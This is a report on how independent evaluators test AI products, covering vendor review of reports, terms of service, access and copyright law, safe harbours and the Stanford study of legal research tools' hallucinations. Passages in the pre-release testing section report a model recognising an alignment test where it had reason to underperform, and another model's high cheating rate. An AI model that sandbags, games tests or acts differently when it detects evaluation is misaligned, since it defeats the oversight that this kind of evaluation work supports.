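Vals planned to repeat its legal study every year, but it appears not to have published a third edition by early December 2026. Its more recent legal work tests general models. In November 2026, for instance, it evaluated 23 of them on legal help for the public, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). Such tests are easier to keep complete, but a law firm can't learn from them how well Lexis+ AI or CoCounsel works.

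### Testing before release

Until a vendor releases a model, outsiders can test it only by invitation. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, have both tested OpenAI's models this way.

OpenAI also gives them records of the model's intermediate reasoning, which can change how a result looks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an Apollo test in which GPT-5.5 had a reason to do badly on purpose, because high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, but in 52 per cent of samples its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, against none in a comparison condition. The answers alone would have made the result look more reassuring than it was.

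In return for access, outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from several contracts. One excerpt lets assessors use their work for non-commercial research if OpenAI first approves the text in writing. It also treats a model's outputs as confidential if the public still can't use that model on the planned publication date. An assessor who finds a serious fault in a model that OpenAI then delays or cancels may therefore be unable to report it. Another excerpt exempts non-commercial research from the confidentiality rules if the results come from a version OpenAI has released to the public.

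When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR and OpenAI informally understood that this review was only for confidential information, and METR says the review changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

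The published reports suggest that vendors use this power sparingly. METR reported in its summary that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with the same software setup. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said that OpenAI's review of another report had removed material including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist, but that none of the cuts affected the conclusions or tone. Anthropic has also allowed criticism. It gave METR non-public material for a review of its February 2026 risk report, and METR (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from AI-automated research was very low. But all of this evidence comes from reports that vendors allowed to appear, and the public might never learn of a report that a vendor had blocked.

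Before the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR had run a project without giving vendors this power. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company could decide which of its own non-public facts METR could disclose, but none could veto the public report. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response.

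Unlike Vals's vendors, each company could leave silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. METR also admits to leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and to avoiding obvious comparisons between companies. It did so partly because its work depends on good relations with them, a pressure that remains even when the contract gives them no veto.

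### Who pays the evaluator

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that no payment depends on the results, but an evaluator that wants repeat work still has the same reason as NewsGuard to be discreet.

METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access. Few evaluators can afford to refuse such funding. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, so that no evaluator has to rely on the company it is testing.

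Vals disclosed in both legal reports that it had a "customer relationship with one or more of the participants", but did not say which, so a reader of the first report can't tell whether Harvey, the top scorer, was a customer. Vals and Harvey also share investors. Sequoia Capital invested in Vals in 2024 and Andreessen Horowitz led its $40 million funding round in August 2026, according to Sacra's *Vals AI*, and both joined Harvey's funding round a month later. The shared investors are not evidence that Vals favoured Harvey in 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz invested in Vals after both reports came out, but any future Vals report on Harvey should disclose them.

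### Terms an evaluator can ask for

Guidance for outside testers of AI is recent and voluntary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members include Britain, the European Union and the United States, has issued best practices for them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, has described how its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". Evaluators still have to negotiate their own contracts and may need a lawyer. METR used the law firm Neal & Leroy for its 2026 agreements.

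The vendor's review should cover only confidential facts, and the contract should define what counts as confidential. Vendors often catch real mistakes, so inviting factual corrections also makes sense, but the evaluator should decide whether to accept them. OpenAI's approval clause covers the whole text, and a vendor can withdraw an informal promise to read such a clause narrowly at any time.

The review also needs a fixed time limit, after which the evaluator may publish. OpenAI's excerpts set no deadline for its approval, so a vendor with the same clause could delay a report by not answering. METR's one week is a useful precedent for a courtesy draft, though a vendor checking hundreds of pages for secrets could reasonably ask for longer.

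The vendor should have no veto over conclusions. If a conclusion depends on confidential evidence, the evaluator can publish the conclusion and say that some of the evidence is missing. METR opens its risk report by stating that, except where noted, it redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The contract should also let the evaluator publish anything it finds by testing the released product. In a comparison of several products, vendors should have to decide before they see their scores whether to withdraw, and should keep access open until the marking is finished.

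Finally, the evaluator needs permission to disclose the arrangement. One of OpenAI's excerpts makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so this permission has to be in the contract. Readers should learn who paid, who supplied free access, who reviewed the text and which vendors withdrew. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses part of this in a label beside each of its 15 model evaluations. Twelve are labelled "Partnership" and three, all of Chinese models, are labelled "No company involvement". METR needed no vendor's permission for those three because the models were already public.

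## Contract terms, access law and safe harbours

METR can negotiate terms when a vendor invites it to test a model, but evaluators who buy an ordinary subscription have to accept the vendor's terms of service, which rarely mention testing. Vendors wrote most of the relevant clauses to stop copying, scraping and misuse, but some of these clauses can also apply to an ordinary accuracy test, in which someone asks a named chatbot factual questions, marks the answers and publishes the scores.

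### No-publication clauses

A no-publication clause forbids customers from publishing test results without the vendor's consent. Software companies often call it a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin, whose research group compared several database programs in 1983. Oracle's program did badly, and the company then banned its customers from publishing benchmarks without permission. Other database companies copied the ban. Amazon Web Services later chose a milder rule that let customers publish a benchmark if they included everything needed to repeat it and allowed Amazon to test the customers' own products in return.

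Express bans on publishing comparative results seem to be rare among the best-known AI vendors. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, tested 11 AI systems on office tasks and checked the public terms of the companies whose services they used. They found no such ban at OpenAI or Anthropic, but one hosting company, which runs other developers' models on its own servers, prohibited benchmarking. The researchers called it Provider P, published none of its raw answers and said they would not name it without written permission.

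Researchers ran the same open-weight model through three hosting companies. It scored 26.12 through DeepInfra, which accepted only four images per request when the test could require thirteen. It scored 62.25 through CoreWeave, which cut answers off at an eighth of the advertised maximum length. The third company had banned benchmarking, and the researchers called it "Provider P" without having received a legal threat from it. Its result was the weakest complete run in the final comparison, but buyers can't tell whose service it was.

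Provider P's terms forbid the test itself, so leaving out the company's name did not undo the breach, but it left the company with little reason to complain. Stenstrom and colleagues all work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, so they had more reason than university researchers to be careful with other vendors' terms.

### Other clauses that can catch a test

The table below sorts the main clauses by what they forbid. The wording comes from Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Harvey's *Evaluation Terms of Service* (2026), which cover free trials of its legal assistant. Cohere's wording comes from a quotation in Abraham and Bucknall.

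| What the clause forbids | Example | Would an ordinary accuracy test break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Cohere: use "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes" | Yes |
| Building a competitor | Anthropic: use "to develop any products or services that compete" | No, unless the evaluator also sells AI products |
| Automated querying | OpenAI: to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" | Yes if a script asks the questions, no if people type them |
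| Reverse engineering | Harvey: attempts to discover the "engineering of the underlying model" | No |
| Getting past safeguards | OpenAI: to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | No, but many safety tests would |
| Disclosing confidential information | Harvey: anything the customer should reasonably know is confidential | Probably not |
| Harming the vendor | Anthropic: conduct exposing it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms" | Arguably, if the scores are bad |

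The clause on automated querying causes the most practical trouble. Anthropic allows scripts only through an API key, the credential developers use to connect software to a model, or with its explicit permission. An evaluator who wants to ask each question fifty times would need a script in practice, so a large test of the consumer chatbot is likely to breach the terms. The evaluator can run the test through the API instead, but the results may not describe the product that consumers use. A small test typed by hand complies, but the vendor can easily dismiss its result as chance.

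Clauses against building a competing product are less of a threat to evaluators than some counts suggest. Abraham and Bucknall counted six companies as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere does so explicitly. For the other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI), they relied on wording about competing products, which one person had coded. A newspaper that scores chatbots isn't building a competing product, but the wording could matter more to a company that sells its own AI system, such as Iterate.ai, or to an evaluator that shares its data with such a company. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic's commercial terms also forbid customers from supporting anyone else's attempt to build a competing product.

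Abraham and Bucknall's best example of such a clause in use is Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off access to its models for OpenAI, a competitor. According to press reports, benchmarking was one of Anthropic's concerns. But Anthropic told *Wired* that it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it called standard industry practice. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would treat an independent accuracy test as competition.

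Confidentiality clauses can restrict more than secrets. Harvey's definition of confidential information depends partly on what a customer should have realised was confidential, which could include unreleased features or private documentation. The same terms give the customer ownership of the answers, so Harvey would struggle to claim that a score based on them is its confidential information. OpenAI and Anthropic also give users any rights they have in their chatbots' answers. An evaluator can therefore normally publish the answers without infringing the vendor's copyright.

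Spoken answers are an exception. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, contain no clause on benchmarking, but they limit ChatGPT's voice output to non-commercial use and forbid distributing it as a standalone recording. A broadcaster that posts clips of ChatGPT reading out false claims could breach these terms, though a transcript would be much safer.

OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement forbids each party to put the other's name on its website or in its media without written permission. Read literally, this would stop a newspaper with a business account from naming OpenAI in its pages. But the clause is headed "No Publicity", and a court would probably treat it as a rule about marketing and endorsements. According to ConductAtlas, a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, so an evaluator should check the current wording.

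Anthropic's clause on reputational harm comes closest to a general ban on bad publicity. It appears near the end of a list of prohibited uses and depends on what Anthropic "reasonably" believes. A court might well limit it to abuses like the others on the list, such as scraping or fraud. But a cautious university lawyer could still object to a study because of it.

OpenAI's 2022 sharing and publication policy invited research publications about its developer service, including work on weaknesses and bias. Its current terms require users to follow a policy of that name.

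### What surveys of AI terms have counted

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies and found that terms written to deter misuse also deterred safety research. Some companies promised not to sue people who reported security holes, but these promises did not cover most research on harmful answers. Few companies explained why they had suspended an account or offered a clear way to appeal. More than 350 researchers, journalists and others signed an open letter asking for better protection.

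In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025 and sorted the restrictions on what users may ask a model to do into 15 categories. Anthropic had rules in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in eight and xAI in seven. All five prohibited some form of "platform abuse", which often included breaching a model's guardrails.

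These rules matter most when test prompts resemble misuse. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI prohibit spreading misinformation, and one third of NewsGuard's prompts imitate a person trying to spread it. NewsGuard's analysts only want to measure the behaviour, but an automated filter may not distinguish their prompts from real misuse. Davidson and colleagues found similar uncertainty for psychologists who use deception in experiments and for social scientists who infer emotions or personal traits.

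The right document can also be hard to find. Google's rules were spread across general terms, developer terms and a policy on prohibited uses. The survey did not count clauses that forbid publication, and a company with few rules on use may still restrict what customers publish.

Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, covered 86 tools, with terms collected between January and May 2025. They coded copyright and dispute clauses and did not count restrictions on testing or publication. Their results are still useful to an evaluator who wants to know what a dispute would involve:

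| Clause | Tools, out of 86 |
|---|---|
| Vendor or other party may change the terms without the other side's consent | 83 |
| User must cover certain costs or claims against the vendor | 75 |
| Disputes go to a specified place | 70 |
| Disputes go to arbitration, a private alternative to court | 47 |
| Dispute proceedings must stay confidential | 13 |

In 47 of the 86 sets of terms, one side could change the contract without giving meaningful notice. An audit that lasts several months may therefore begin under one set of terms and finish under another. Saving a dated copy of the terms on each day of testing takes little effort and could settle a later dispute about which terms applied.

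Even special access programmes may not state what a researcher can publish. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises the programmes that African evaluation projects used. It lists the publication terms of Cohere's research grant as "Not disclosed", so applicants can't tell in advance whether a grant would free them from the benchmarking ban in Cohere's ordinary terms.

### What a vendor would have to prove

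In most US states, a vendor that sues for breach of contract must show that the evaluator accepted the terms, that the vendor met its own obligations, that the evaluator broke a term and that the breach caused a loss. Acceptance is usually easy to prove, because American courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking "I agree", but loss is much harder to prove.

Suppose a consumer group breaches a chatbot's terms by using a script to ask it 2,000 questions, then publishes its poor score. A business customer reads the report and cancels a $1 million contract. The script used some of the vendor's computing time, which the subscription may have paid for. But the customer left because of the score, and would have left even if volunteers had typed the questions. A no-publication clause would make the vendor's case much stronger, because publishing the score would then be a breach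 that led to the lost contract.

American courts are also reluctant to award damages for harm to reputation unless the company proves that the report was false. In *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999), television reporters used false job applications to get work at a supermarket chain and secretly filmed how it handled food. The chain sued for fraud and trespass rather than defamation, and sought damages for the losses that followed the broadcast. The appeals court refused to award them, leaving the chain with $2 in damages.

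A federal judge in California applied similar reasoning to a technology company in 2024. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had used a scraping tool to collect posts from X, formerly Twitter, and reported that hate speech was spreading there. X Corp. sued for breach of its terms but did not claim defamation. It sought at least tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He dismissed the contract claim under California's anti-SLAPP law, which allows early dismissal of lawsuits aimed at silencing speech on public matters. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The trial court's ruling does not bind other judges, but it is the closest precedent for an evaluator who breaks a rule on automated access and publishes accurate criticism.

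In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers promised a source anonymity but printed his name, and he lost his job as a result. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent him from suing over the broken promise. A vendor with an express no-publication clause would rely on *Cohen* and argue that the evaluator had agreed not to publish. The evaluator would answer that clicking to accept terms does not amount to knowingly giving up the right to criticise a chatbot. The outcome is hard to predict, especially if the evaluator is a company with its own lawyers.

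The contract may also limit what the vendor can recover. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement capped each side's liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, so an evaluator who had spent $300 would normally have owed at most $300. The cap did not apply to "willful misconduct", which might include deliberately breaking a rule. Harvey's trial terms bar either side from claiming lost profits and cap liability for breaches of confidentiality at $500,000. The consumer terms of OpenAI and Anthropic cap only the vendor's liability.

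Legal fees may be a bigger worry than damages. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover its costs, including reasonable lawyers' fees, arising from a breach or alleged breach. OpenAI's consumer terms put a similar duty only on businesses and organisations, and only for third-party claims. Many courts read such clauses as covering only third-party claims unless the wording clearly includes lawsuits between the parties. Anthropic therefore might not be able to recover its fees from a user it sues, but few individuals would want to pay for a court case to find out.

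A vendor may care more about stopping publication than about winning damages. American courts rarely block speech in advance, and in 2017 CrowdStrike failed to get a court order stopping the testing company NSS Labs from publishing. A vendor has a better chance of getting an order if the publication would reveal confidential information. Both Harvey's terms and OpenAI's 2025 business agreement state that money alone would not make up for a leak of confidential information, which supports a vendor's request for an order.

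Closing an evaluator's account is far cheaper for a vendor than any of this. OpenAI may suspend an account if it determines that the user's activity "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI", and Anthropic may end access at any time without notice. Neither company has to prove a loss. In 2023 and 2024 the image company Midjourney repeatedly banned Reid Southen, an artist who was showing that its product could reproduce frames from well-known films. He could still publish what he had found, but a ban stops an evaluator from repeating a test or checking a vendor's claim that it has fixed a fault. A university could also lose an account that its other researchers need. OpenAI offers an appeal, but if that takes weeks, it is little help to a newsroom with a deadline.

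### Laws that protect published reviews

New York State won the best-known case against a no-publication clause. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, had printed a notice forbidding customers to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. After *Network World* magazine gave one of its security products a poor review in 1999, the company cited the notice and demanded a retraction. The state sued, and in 2003 a court barred the company from using the notice.

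The court found the notice deceptive under state law because it referred to "rules and regulations", which could have led customers to think that the ban came from the government, and because it included a restriction on reviews that the licence agreement did not contain. The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests, since the court did not hold that a clearly written no-publication clause in the contract itself would always be void.

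The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, a federal law, protects individual customers much more. It voids any term in a standard contract that bars them from reviewing a product, charges them for doing so or takes over the rights in their review. The Act covers a "performance assessment" as well as an ordinary review, so it should protect someone who pays for a chatbot, tests it by hand and publishes the score. It would probably also prevent Anthropic from enforcing its clause on reputational harm against such a review. The Federal Trade Commission and the states enforce the Act, and an individual can cite it as a defence.

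Many professional evaluators may fall outside the Act. It protects an "individual" who is party to the contract, and a newspaper, university or consumer group usually holds the account in its own name. The Act doesn't cover contracts that the customer had a real chance to negotiate. It applies to terms that a company uses when selling or leasing something, so it may not cover free chatbots. It protects the review but not the testing method, so a vendor can still enforce a ban on scripts. Vendors can also still sue for defamation and protect trade secrets.

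Health-record software has a stronger rule, because hospitals found that their contracts prevented them from warning each other about dangerous faults. The 21st Century Cures Act, also passed in 2016, bars companies with federally certified record software from restricting communication about its usability, security or users' experiences. It protects organisations as well as individuals. Under the Act's 2020 rules, vendors may place some limits on screenshots and on details that users can't see, but may not block reports of safety hazards to government agencies. An AI tool for writing medical notes falls outside the ban if its maker has no certified product.

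The EU's 2009 Software Directive lets anyone with the right to use a copy of a program observe, study and test how it works, and it voids contrary contract terms. This can help someone who has installed the software, but it may not help a chatbot's users, who normally have no copy of the program because it runs on the vendor's servers.

### Computer-access and copyright law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access, and it lets some victims sue. For years, companies argued that anyone who broke a website's terms was exceeding authorised access. In 2020, a federal court in Washington, DC, held that breaking a public website's terms was not in itself a crime under the Act. Academics had brought the case because they wanted to create fake profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination.

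The Supreme Court narrowed the law the following year in *Van Buren v. United States*. A Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money, which his department's rules forbade. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. A person breaks this law by entering a part of a computer that is closed to them, but not by using an open part for an improper purpose.

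An evaluator with a valid account is authorized to use the chatbot, so asking it tax questions and publishing the mistakes is very unlikely to break this law. The risk grows if the evaluator opens an account under another name after the vendor bans them, or if the test reaches other customers' data. Jailbreaks are harder to classify because a safety filter restricts what the model will say, and it is unclear whether bypassing one counts as entering an off-limits part of the computer. The Court also left open whether a written policy can make access unauthorized or whether only a technical barrier can.

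A defendant can defeat a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and still be liable for breach of contract. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit found that the data company hiQ probably did not violate the Act by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year a trial judge ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. In the X case, the claim under the Act failed because X had not properly alleged the kind of technical loss that a civil claim requires.

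In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. It also tells prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone broke a website's terms, which is more useful to someone testing a product's accuracy. But it does not bind state prosecutors or stop a vendor from suing, and the department can withdraw it.

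Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act separately bans breaking technical locks, including those on software. The Copyright Office reviews requests for exemptions every three years. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to bypass the protections on generative AI models so they could study bias and other harmful behaviour. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported protecting such research.

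The Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption from Section 1201 in October 2024. It accepted that the research was valuable but found that the problems researchers described, such as account bans and restrictive terms, did not come from that law. An exemption would not have stopped a vendor from closing an account. The Office's reasoning also suggests that many tests run through an ordinary chat window don't break a technical lock, so the refusal was less damaging than it sounded. The current exemptions, including one for good-faith security research, run until October 2027, when the next set is due.

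### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a vendor's promise or a legal rule that good-faith testing within stated limits will not lead to legal action or loss of an account. Most existing safe harbours grew out of security research.

HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised research. A charge of unauthorised access is hard to sustain against someone who had permission.

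HackerOne's AI safe harbour binds only the organisations that adopt it, and only for AI systems they own or control. HackerOne named Anthropic as a customer in the announcement, but that does not mean Anthropic has adopted the safe harbour. If a shop's chatbot runs on another company's model, the shop can't authorise tests of the model. HackerOne described the safe harbour as supporting "responsible disclosure" and did not promise that researchers could publish their results.

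AI vendors' own programmes have mostly covered narrower problems. OpenAI started paying for reports of security flaws in April 2023 but excluded problems with the content of a model's answers. Researchers had to keep their findings confidential until OpenAI cleared them for release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. When Google launched a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, it also excluded jailbreaks and content problems, and asked people to report them through the product instead. Anthropic paid for jailbreaks in a 2024 programme with HackerOne, but the programme was open only to researchers it had invited.

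Since 2023, Belgian law has included a safe harbour for people who look for security flaws without permission. It protects them from prosecution if they act proportionately and promptly report what they find to the affected organisation and the national cybersecurity centre. They need the centre's consent to publish the flaw.

| Safe harbour | Who is bound | What it covers | Does it protect publication? |
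|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy (2022) | US federal prosecutors | Good-faith security research | Not from civil claims |
| HackerOne framework (2026) | Organisations that adopt it | Good-faith research on their own AI systems | No promise in the announcement |
| OpenAI's security programme (2023) | OpenAI | Security flaws, excluding model answers | After OpenAI's clearance |
| Belgian law (2023) | Belgian authorities | Security flaws | With official consent |

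None of these safe harbours was designed for a consumer group that finds a chatbot giving bad tax advice and wants to tell the public. The finding isn't a security flaw, and the group has no reason to wait for the vendor's permission. A journalist who joins a vendor's programme for legal protection could end up less free to publish, by accepting a confidentiality rule that did not apply before.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour, which would stop vendors from suing over good-faith research, and a technical one, which would stop them from closing accounts because of it. The technical one matters more for most accuracy tests, because suspension is much more likely than a lawsuit. To keep abusers from claiming the same protection, vendors could let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers, or provide an independent review of suspensions. Outside approval can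 be slow, however, and tends to favour people at well-known institutions.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a standard "Research Use" addendum to vendors' terms, which would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. This would suit universities, but most newspapers and consumer groups have no ethics board. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbour for benchmarking, which would not depend on each vendor's goodwill. They suggest it could require a transparent method, notice to the vendor within a fixed period and non-commercial intent. Requiring non-commercial intent could exclude Vals AI and NewsGuard, which sell testing, and perhaps any newspaper that charges its readers. A test of good faith based on the method and the evaluator's conflicts of interest would protect more of those who now publish failure reports.

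## Testing so that the published number can be defended

A vendor that doesn't enforce its contract terms can still dispute an evaluator's result, as two legal publishers did in 2024. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. These tools look up cases and statutes in the vendor's database and pass them to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters had said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content.

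### How the researchers ran the test

On 22 March 2024 the researchers, from Stanford and Yale, preregistered the study by filing their 202 questions with a public registry before running the test. They had tried only one of the questions on any tool beforehand, so nobody could plausibly accuse them of picking questions that the tools had already failed.

LexisNexis's terms prohibit automated access, and the researchers pasted each question into the products by hand, starting a new conversation each time. They also asked GPT-4 the questions. It was then OpenAI's leading model and had no legal database to search.

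"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counted an answer as a hallucination if it made any false statement or cited a source that did not support it, which is broader than the everyday meaning of making things up. For instance, when asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that another judge had decided. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in a narrow sense, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would have been badly misled. The paper classed refusals, and correct answers without citations, as incomplete.

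One of three people with legal expertise marked each answer. A fourth person, who saw the written rules but not the first marks, marked a random sample of 48 answers and agreed with the first mark on 41 (85.4 per cent). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers reasonably call this substantial, although some individual marks could still be disputed.

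| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated 34 times, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. Of its 74 complete answers, 34 contained hallucinations (46 per cent), compared with 34 of 165 for Lexis+ AI (21 per cent). A single failure rate would have made the two tools look equally reliable.

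### The wrong product, then the right one

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not test Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only the company's how-to guides, checklists and similar articles. They acknowledged that it was a more limited product, but still compared it with Lexis+ AI, which searches case law and statutes.

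Critics objected at once, as LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) describes. In *AI on Trial*, Thomson Reuters said it had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions its articles didn't cover. Many of the incomplete answers were therefore the product working as intended. LexisNexis promoted the mismatched comparison in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, announcing that its tool was accurate more than three times as often as its rival's.

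Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at a law firm, told Lerner of Law360, which LexisNexis owns, that the study may have "put a stain on academics" doing this kind of research. That seems harsh, since Thomson Reuters had kept the right product from the researchers, but the comparison was still unfair. The researchers could have published only the Lexis+ AI score and reported Thomson Reuters's three refusals.

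Thomson Reuters then provided access to AI-Assisted Research, the product it had recommended. The company says it did this just before publication, while the researchers say it was just after. The researchers ran the same questions on the product between 23 and 27 May and released a revised paper on 30 May. AI-Assisted Research gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

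LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that part of the gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI may come from answer length. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and a single false statement was enough to fail an answer. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and kept its own error rate per word, it would have failed about 26 per cent of the questions. By that rough calculation, length explains about half the gap.

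### How 33 per cent and 10 per cent can both be correct

In June 2024 Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, answered the revised study in a post for Thomson Reuters. The company's own tests, which used hundreds of real research questions, had shown accuracy of "approximately 90%". Two lawyers had graded each answer, and a more senior one had settled disagreements. Dahn said that the study included types of question that Westlaw very rarely or never received.

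The mix of easy and hard questions can easily produce a gap this large. Suppose a tool fails 5 per cent of easy questions and 40 per cent of hard ones. If one question in seven is hard, the tool fails 10 per cent of the test. If four in five are hard, it fails 33 per cent. Both figures are correct, and a lawyer who mostly asks easy questions will find the lower one more useful.

The Stanford researchers wanted to find out whether the vendors had solved hallucination, and they deliberately made their questions challenging. They did not present 33 per cent as the failure rate in everyday use, which would require knowing what customers ask. Even a 10 per cent error rate would leave lawyers with plenty to check, although Thomson Reuters has not said how many of its errors would count as hallucinations.

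However, the study's own results suggest that the mix of question types can't be the whole explanation.

| Type of question | Number | Example | Westlaw hallucinations | Lexis+ AI hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | The four factors in the fair use test | 27 (34%) | 16 (20%) |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | A rule on which federal appeals courts disagree | 29 (41%) | 13 (19%) |
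| False premise | 22 | A case making it theft to absorb sunlight meant for solar panels | 5 (23%) | 4 (18%) |
| Factual recall | 30 | The year a court decided a case | 5 (17%) | 1 (3%) |

Westlaw's lowest rate for any question type was 17 per cent, so no mix of these four types would bring its overall rate down to 10 per cent. The false-premise questions did not inflate the overall rate either, since it would have been 34 per cent without them. Either Thomson Reuters' questions were easier within each type, or its graders were more lenient, perhaps by overlooking false statements that did not affect the main answer. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn argued for the word "errors" because people often use "hallucination" to mean only fabrication.

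Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *There is no free benchmark*, also think different questions may explain the discrepancy, but say nobody can tell without knowing how Thomson Reuters built its test. Two of them worked on the Stanford study, so they are not neutral, but they are right that only one side published enough to check. An evaluator faced with a vendor's better figure should ask the vendor for its questions and grading rules, and report any refusal.

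### What is known of later versions

All these results describe products from the spring of 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel in August 2025. It also describes a federal appeals court decision from April 2026 about a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel. The cases cited were real, but the brief contained false quotations and misleading arguments. This is evidence that errors still reach courts, but a single brief can't establish how often they do.

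The most useful later test is *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which tried both companies' tools for surveying the law of all fifty states on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool was right 58 per cent of the time and Lexis+ AI 64 per cent. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50 per cent. These figures don't show whether either company has improved since 2024, because the task was different.

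*From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that tests of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that the existing studies measure different things. Vals AI's 2025 test of legal research did not include either company. Nobody appears to have published results for the 202 questions on the current products, so a journalist who writes today that Westlaw's AI "hallucinates a third of the time" is describing a product from 2024.

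### What 200 answers can show

Suppose an evaluator puts 200 questions to two invented products. Tool A fails 66 (33 per cent) and Tool B fails 34 (17 per cent). A different 200 questions of the same kind would give slightly different results, and a 95 per cent confidence interval shows roughly how different.

For Tool A, the standard error is the square root of 0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 200, which is about 0.033. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.5 percentage points either way, or a range of 26.5 to 39.5 per cent. The Wilson formula, which works better for small samples and rates near zero, gives about 27 to 40 per cent for Tool A and about 12 to 23 per cent for Tool B.

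| Claim | Do the numbers support it? |
|---|---|
| Tool A failed more often than Tool B on questions like these | Yes: the gap is 16 points, with an interval of about 8 to 24 |
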